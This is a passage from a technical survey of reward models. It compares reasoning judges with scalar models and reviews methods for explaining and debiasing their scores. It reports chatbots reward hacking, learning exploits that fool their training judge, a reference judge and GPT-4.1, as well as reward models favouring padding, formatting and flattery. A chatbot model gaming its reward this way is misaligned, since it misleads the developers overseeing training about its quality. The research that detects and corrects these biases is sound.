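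The score-only judges are similar to scalar reward models, except that they generate the score as a token. All of them led to reward hacking, in which the chatbot's scores keep rising under the judge that trains it while falling under the reference judge. Larger score-only judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Chatbots trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving under both the training judge and the reference judge.

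| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled first | 85.9 | High reference scores |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled first | 89.3 | High reference scores |

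Agreement, scored so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, was a poor predictor of what happened in training. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, and the one with the lowest did not. Good rubrics also didn't prevent reward hacking, at least with a judge that didn't reason about them.

The reasoning judges' success depended on distillation, using reasoning from the same model that later graded the chatbots. Most developers want to satisfy people, and they have no transcripts of the reasoning behind each human preference to train a judge on. RM-R1 learned to imitate reasoning from Claude and o3, but its labels came from several other sources, so this result may not carry over to it.

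The high reference scores were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the chatbots had learned to exploit the judges. The same exploits also worked on the reference judge and on GPT-4.1, which ranked one of these small chatbots above much stronger models in creative writing. A judge that has learned to reason like the reference judge probably shares its weaknesses, so a chatbot that learns to fool one may fool both.

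*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for creative writing, again with judges trained from Qwen3 models. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but training with judges that only gave an answer produced better writers in seven of eight matched settings. With judge and writer both at 4 billion parameters, the writer trained with the answer-only judge peaked at an Elo rating (a scale based on wins and losses, as in chess) of 961. The writer trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better writers than the finished, more accurate ones.

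The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed for Liu and colleagues. Each study may also have partly measured how closely a judge resembles its reference judge. Reasoning judges won in Liu and colleagues' study, where the reference reasons before scoring, and answer-only judges won in Raychev and colleagues' study, where the reference answers directly. Raychev and colleagues caution that their two kinds of judge also had different training objectives, and a follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive.

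Lee and colleagues' results slightly favour reasoning. The chatbot trained with LatentRM won 58.5 per cent of the time against one trained with the scalar model, but only 51.5 per cent against one trained with the generative model. It beat the untrained chatbot slightly less often than it beat the scalar-trained one, 56.9 per cent of the time, so training with the scalar model may have made the chatbot slightly worse. The RationaleRM experiments suggest that the quality of the reasoning also matters, since training with a judge rewarded for good reasons produced a better chatbot than training with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts.

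### Noticing exploitation

A developer who watched only the scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment would have thought the training had succeeded, and checking against a second, stronger judge would have made it look even better. Written rationales give the developer something else to check. In one judgment that Liu and colleagues print, the reference judge repeats a false claim from the chatbot's answer as fact and gives the answer full marks. A person who read that judgment next to the user's request would quickly see that something was wrong.

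This check works even if the rationale is unfaithful, because a false statement in it is still a reason to investigate the judge. But Liu and colleagues found the problem by reading the answers, which a developer with a scalar model could also have done.

Rationales should help more with problems that are hard to see in any single answer. If the share of judgments that praise thoroughness rose from 20 to 60 per cent during a training run, a developer would have good reason to check whether the answers were getting padded. Rationales help in this way only if they include what the judge rewards, and those of the length-biased judge in the Berlin Wall example would not.

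Nobody can read every rationale from a run with millions of judgments, and having another language model read them is risky. The reference judge kept accepting the exploitative answers even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against them. A model that reads only the rationales might do worse, because it would see a coherent argument for a high score without the answer that misled the judge. People would still need to read a random sample of answers, and for a scalar model they would need other ways to find out what affects its scores.

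## Finding the reasons behind a scalar score

A scalar reward model outputs a score without reasons, but anyone who can run it can edit a response, score it again and see whether the result changes. A developer who also has the model's weights can trace the score back through the network. Researchers have used both methods to find out what scores depend on and, with mixed success, to remove unwanted influences.

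### Rewriting a response and scoring it again

In an invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A reads "Boil it for six minutes. In other words, six minutes in boiling water will give you a soft yolk." Response B reads "Boil it for about six minutes." A scalar model scores A higher, and a developer suspects that it rewards the repetition.

| Version | Score |
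|---|---|
| A as written | 3.0 |
| A without its second sentence | 2.3 |
| A reworded at the same length | 2.9 |
| B as written | 2.2 |
| B with A's second sentence added | 2.8 |

Deleting A's second sentence, which only repeats earlier content, lowers A's score by 0.7. Adding the same sentence to B raises B's score by 0.6. Rewording A changes its score by only 0.1, so rewriting alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, deleting the repetition lowers A's chance of beating B from 69 to 52 per cent.

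The developer still can't tell whether the model rewards repetition or length. To test this, the developer could replace the second sentence with an equally long remark about washing the pan. If A still scored 3.0, length would be the better explanation.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, automated this kind of test. Their explainer is a small language model that reads a prompt, two responses and which response the reward model scored higher. It then proposes behaviours that may explain the preference, such as restating an equation before solving it. Another language model adds behaviour *m* to the lower-scored response *y*ᴸ and removes it from the higher-scored response *y*ᴴ, changing as little else as possible. The same reward model scores the new versions, and the explanation passes if both scores move the right way:

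$$r(y^L_{+m}) > r(y^L) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(y^H_{-m}) < r(y^H)$$

The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 pairs. It then writes four sets of explanations for each of another 4,000 pairs, and the team puts them through the rewriting test. DPO trains the explainer to prefer the explanations that passed over those that failed. This steers it away from plausible explanations that don't predict the scores, whereas RM-R1's training never tests its reasons this way.

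He and colleagues tested the result on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The baselines were GPT-4o and an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes, such as clarity. The figures are the percentages of explanations that passed in both directions, and the ranges cover three explainers.

| Scalar model | Fixed attributes | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after DPO |
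|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1 | 35.6 | 31.8–33.0 | 44.4–48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 25.5–27.7 | 38.0–41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 35.9–39.9 | 42.9–45.3 |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed. The test is also lenient, because even a tiny change in the right direction counts. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass both halves. The fixed-attribute method passed each half less than 30 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some explanations may therefore have failed the test because the rewriting model couldn't make a usable edit, and the explainer may have improved partly by learning to propose behaviours that are easier to edit.

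An explanation can pass the test while accounting for little of the gap between two scores. In one published example, a user asked "Why are waves always on land?", and the explanation was that the higher-scoring response invited the user to specify the type of wave. Removing the invitation lowered that response's score from 4.625 to 4.312. The other response scored −4.156, so the invitation accounted for about 0.3 points of the 8.8-point gap. Adding an invitation to the lower-scoring response raised its score by 2.5, but the edit also deleted a stray question about water waves on the moon, which may explain part of the rise.

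In a much more informative example, the task was to solve 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0. The correct answer is −1, and both responses were wrong. One gave 24 with worked steps and scored 4.812, while the other gave only the answer 4 and scored 2.391. Removing the steps lowered the first score by 3.586, to below the second. The reward model had favoured the first response largely because of its presentation, and a developer could learn this without a written explanation from the model.

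He and colleagues also used the explainer to find biases and train against them. They took pairs where RM-Mistral-7B disagreed with people and looked for explanations that passed the test. These explanations involved features such as padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They rewrote rejected responses to include such features and retrained the model on them, mixed with ordinary pairs. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial features, rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. Training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. The explanations mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0 to 74.5 per cent, but only to 70.1 with ordinary data.

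### Adding up the parts of a score

A scalar model's last layer turns a list of several thousand activations, *h*, into a score with a fixed list of weights, *w*. The earlier layers each add something to a running total that becomes *h*, so the score splits exactly into their contributions:

$$r = w^\top h + b = w^\top h_{\text{input}} + \sum_{\ell} w^\top c_\ell + b$$

Here *c*ₗ is what component *ℓ* adds, *h*_input is the starting value, and *b* is a constant. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library built around this sum. A model that writes text has no single equivalent of *w*, because its output is a probability for every possible next token.

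A component's contribution to the sum is a poor guide to its causal effect on the score. Nadaf compared each component's contribution with the effect of patching in its activations from the other response. In one helpfulness pair, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution to a Skywork model's score, 5.6 points. Patching that component had almost no effect, while patching one in the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Across three pairs, the average rank correlation between contribution and patching effect was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for a second model.

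Three pairs per model are too few to establish a general rule. A large effect in the first layer is also weak evidence of where the preference forms, since every later layer depends on the first. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an exact breakdown of a score explains what caused it.

### Removing a bias from the activations

A more practical approach is to look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a known bias, and remove it. *One Bias After Another* does this for five scalar models. To find the direction for hesitant wording, the researchers gave each model the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the final activations for each version, took the difference and scaled it to length 1. This gives a probe, *p*, and subtracting a response's component along *p* removes the bias:

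$$p = \frac{\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}\rVert} \qquad\qquad h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

If the last layer is linear, the new score is *r* − (*p*ᵀ*h*)(*w*ᵀ*p*). Suppose a hesitant answer measures 2 along *p*, and each unit in that direction lowers the score by 0.5. Hesitation then lowers the answer's score by 1 point, which the correction adds back.

Before the correction, adding hesitant wording to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. The models also scored confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones. Removing the direction reduced both problems. An older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalised them and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A developer who assumed that every reward model favours long answers would have corrected those newer models the wrong way.

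The length correction also worked in best-of-N sampling with 64 answers per question. On school mathematics problems, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. General accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1 per cent before the various corrections and between 69.3 and 70.1 per cent after them.

The method worked poorly on flattery. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model could answer correctly, the models agreed with the user in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. The models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled particular language models' writing, and the researchers doubt that a simple correction would remove this bias.

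### Switching off features and neurons

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, target formatting with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning. They found one that responds to the asterisks marking bold text in Markdown. They compared 500 responses with plain-text copies, picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

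Across six models, accuracy on RM-Bench's hardest comparisons rose by an average of 7.3 points. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy ones, where the correct answer is also the more elaborate one, so a preference for elaborate answers helps.

Sun and colleagues argue that this kind of correction requires a sparse autoencoder, because overall accuracy fell to between 48 and 60 per cent when they instead subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations. But the probes in *One Bias After Another* also come from average differences, and correcting with them left accuracy almost intact. Sun and colleagues subtracted the same full difference from every response in several early layers, even if the response had no formatting. The probe method changes only the final activations and removes only as much of the difference as each response contains.

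Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found individual neurons in reward models whose activity rises or falls with response length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words copied from the prompt. During scoring, they fixed these neurons, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, at their median values. This barely changed accuracy on RM-Bench, but it had a larger effect on chatbot training. When the 2-billion-parameter reward model labelled the training preferences for a Llama chatbot, the correction raised the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 37.5 to 41.9 per cent. Labels from the much larger INF-ORM gave a rate of 40.6 per cent.

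A simple length penalty did even better on that measure, at 44.5 per cent, but it lowered the unadjusted win rate from 47.5 to 40.2 per cent. The neuron method raised the unadjusted rate from 47.5 to 50.1 per cent.

### Tracing a bias to the training data

The methods above correct a finished model. *Patterning in Practice* instead estimates which training pairs produced a bias, then retrains the model with different weights on those pairs. It relies on a quantity called susceptibility, which estimates how a benchmark loss would change if one training pair counted for more. The researchers sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and recorded two things for each: its loss *φ* on part of a benchmark, and its loss *ℓ* on the training pair relative to the average training loss *L*. The susceptibility is

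$$\chi = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell - L)$$

If the altered models that fit a pair unusually well also do well on the benchmark, the covariance is positive and *χ* is negative. Giving that pair more weight should then reduce the benchmark loss. The researchers combined these estimates into a weight for every pair to try to improve results on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and worsen them on the easy ones. About 5 per cent of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preference label.

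Retraining Gemma 2 9B with the new weights raised accuracy on the hard comparisons from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, so the small drop on RewardBench 2, from 77.4 to 76.0, is a useful check. However, they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The table shows changes in percentage points on RM-Bench. The models differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

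| Method | Scalar model | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off features | Average of six Llama models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| Fixing neurons | GRM, 2B | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| Fixing neurons | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Reweighting the data | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |

Reweighting had one serious side effect. Accuracy fell by 44.1 points on the easy comparisons for RM-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. To find the cause, the researchers looked for training pairs that teach a model to prefer answering over refusing. They found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The new weights had reduced the influence of these pairs to about a quarter of normal on average. When the researchers restored the pairs' full weight and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points,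 with no loss on the hard comparisons.

This method explains a bias at a deeper level than a score or a rationale can, and the retraining tested that explanation directly. But it takes a lot of compute, with about 2,000 hours on B200 processors needed to estimate the susceptibilities before any retraining. The same weights worked well on smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, but improved Llama 3.1 8B by only 2.8 points on the hard comparisons.

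### Building named criteria into the score

Before reasoning reward models appeared, some researchers tried to make scalar scores readable by splitting them into named parts. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, which gives each response 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It learned to predict these from existing ratings. A small second network reads the prompt and sets the weights, so that safety can count for more when a request is risky. The final score is the weighted sum

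$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\big)$$

The weights *g*ᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. The *λ*ᵢ term is there because most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. If a response scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity, and *λ* is 0.5, its adjusted helpfulness is 0.5. Wang and colleagues chose each *λ* so that the adjusted score did not correlate with verbosity across a reference dataset.

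They argue that if 60 per cent of a score came from length and 40 per cent from helpfulness, this design would let a developer see the problem and change the weights. ArmoRM was accurate for its time, scoring 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary scalar model it started from.

As in ReVeR, the total follows arithmetically from the component scores, but a component may not measure what its name suggests. All 19 scores come from the same activations, and most of them correlated with verbosity before the correction. Length can still affect the "correctness" score on a particular prompt even after that correlation is removed across the dataset. The rewriting test could check this. Adding a factual error to a response should lower its correctness score and leave its coherence score roughly the same, while padding should leave correctness unchanged.

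Criteria can also shape a scalar model that returns only a number. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, then rewrite answers to be better or worse on one of them at a time. They trained a scalar model to distinguish the better versions from the worse ones. They also paired answers with unrelated questions and trained the model to score those answers as equally bad, so that style alone wouldn't raise the score. Average accuracy on RewardBench improved by up to 5.4 per cent.

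### Running the same tests on RM-R1

He and colleagues tested only scalar models, but their rewriting test would also work on RM-R1, whose rationale supplies predictions to check. In the sickle-cell judgment, the rationale counts vision loss against response A's accuracy, so deleting that item should make RM-R1 less likely to choose B. The rationale never mentions length, so shortening B without dropping any information should make little difference. If the first edit had no effect and the second changed the verdict, the rationale would be a poor account of what mattered. The same edits would also show what a scalar model is sensitive to, but a scalar model gives no reasons to check against the results.

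Passing this test would show that the stated reasons match what affects the verdict, but we could show that the rationale helped produce the verdict only by editing the rationale.

Small effects are much easier to measure in a scalar model. In Shinoda and colleagues' example about why leaves change colour, FsfairX scored a well-formatted wrong answer at −3.0312 and a plain correct one at −3.0468. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the wrong answer had a 50.4 per cent chance of being preferred, so the model had almost no preference. An A or B verdict would have recorded the same error without showing how close the scores were.

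Suppose an edit lowers RM-R1's chance of choosing A from 70 to 60 per cent. One judgment of each version would probably show no change. A researcher would need about 350 judgments of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At 1,000 tokens per judgment, that is 700,000 tokens for one edit to one pair. In a scalar model, the same change in probability corresponds to a fall of about 0.44 in the gap between the two responses' scores, which the researcher can measure by scoring the edited response once.

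Reading the probability of the verdict token instead of the letter helps little, because that probability is usually close to 1 once the judge has written its rationale. A researcher would still have to average over many rationales to study a single judgment. A general bias can be detected with only a few judgments per pair, because the effect is averaged over several hundred pairs.

The internal methods would need more adaptation, because the studies of probes, features and neurons all corrected scalar models. In RM-R1, removing a direction for length could change the rubric, the evaluation and the verdict at different points, and a researcher would have to work out which change mattered.

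RewardExplainer's feedback could also help to train RM-R1. Developers could reward a stated reason if editing the responses to match it changed the verdict as expected. This would penalise reasons that don't affect the verdict, which RM-R1's own training does not do. It would also take a lot of compute. If each of RM-R1's seven judgments of a training pair had four criteria and each criterion needed two edits, every pair would require 56 rewrites and several new judgments of each rewrite.
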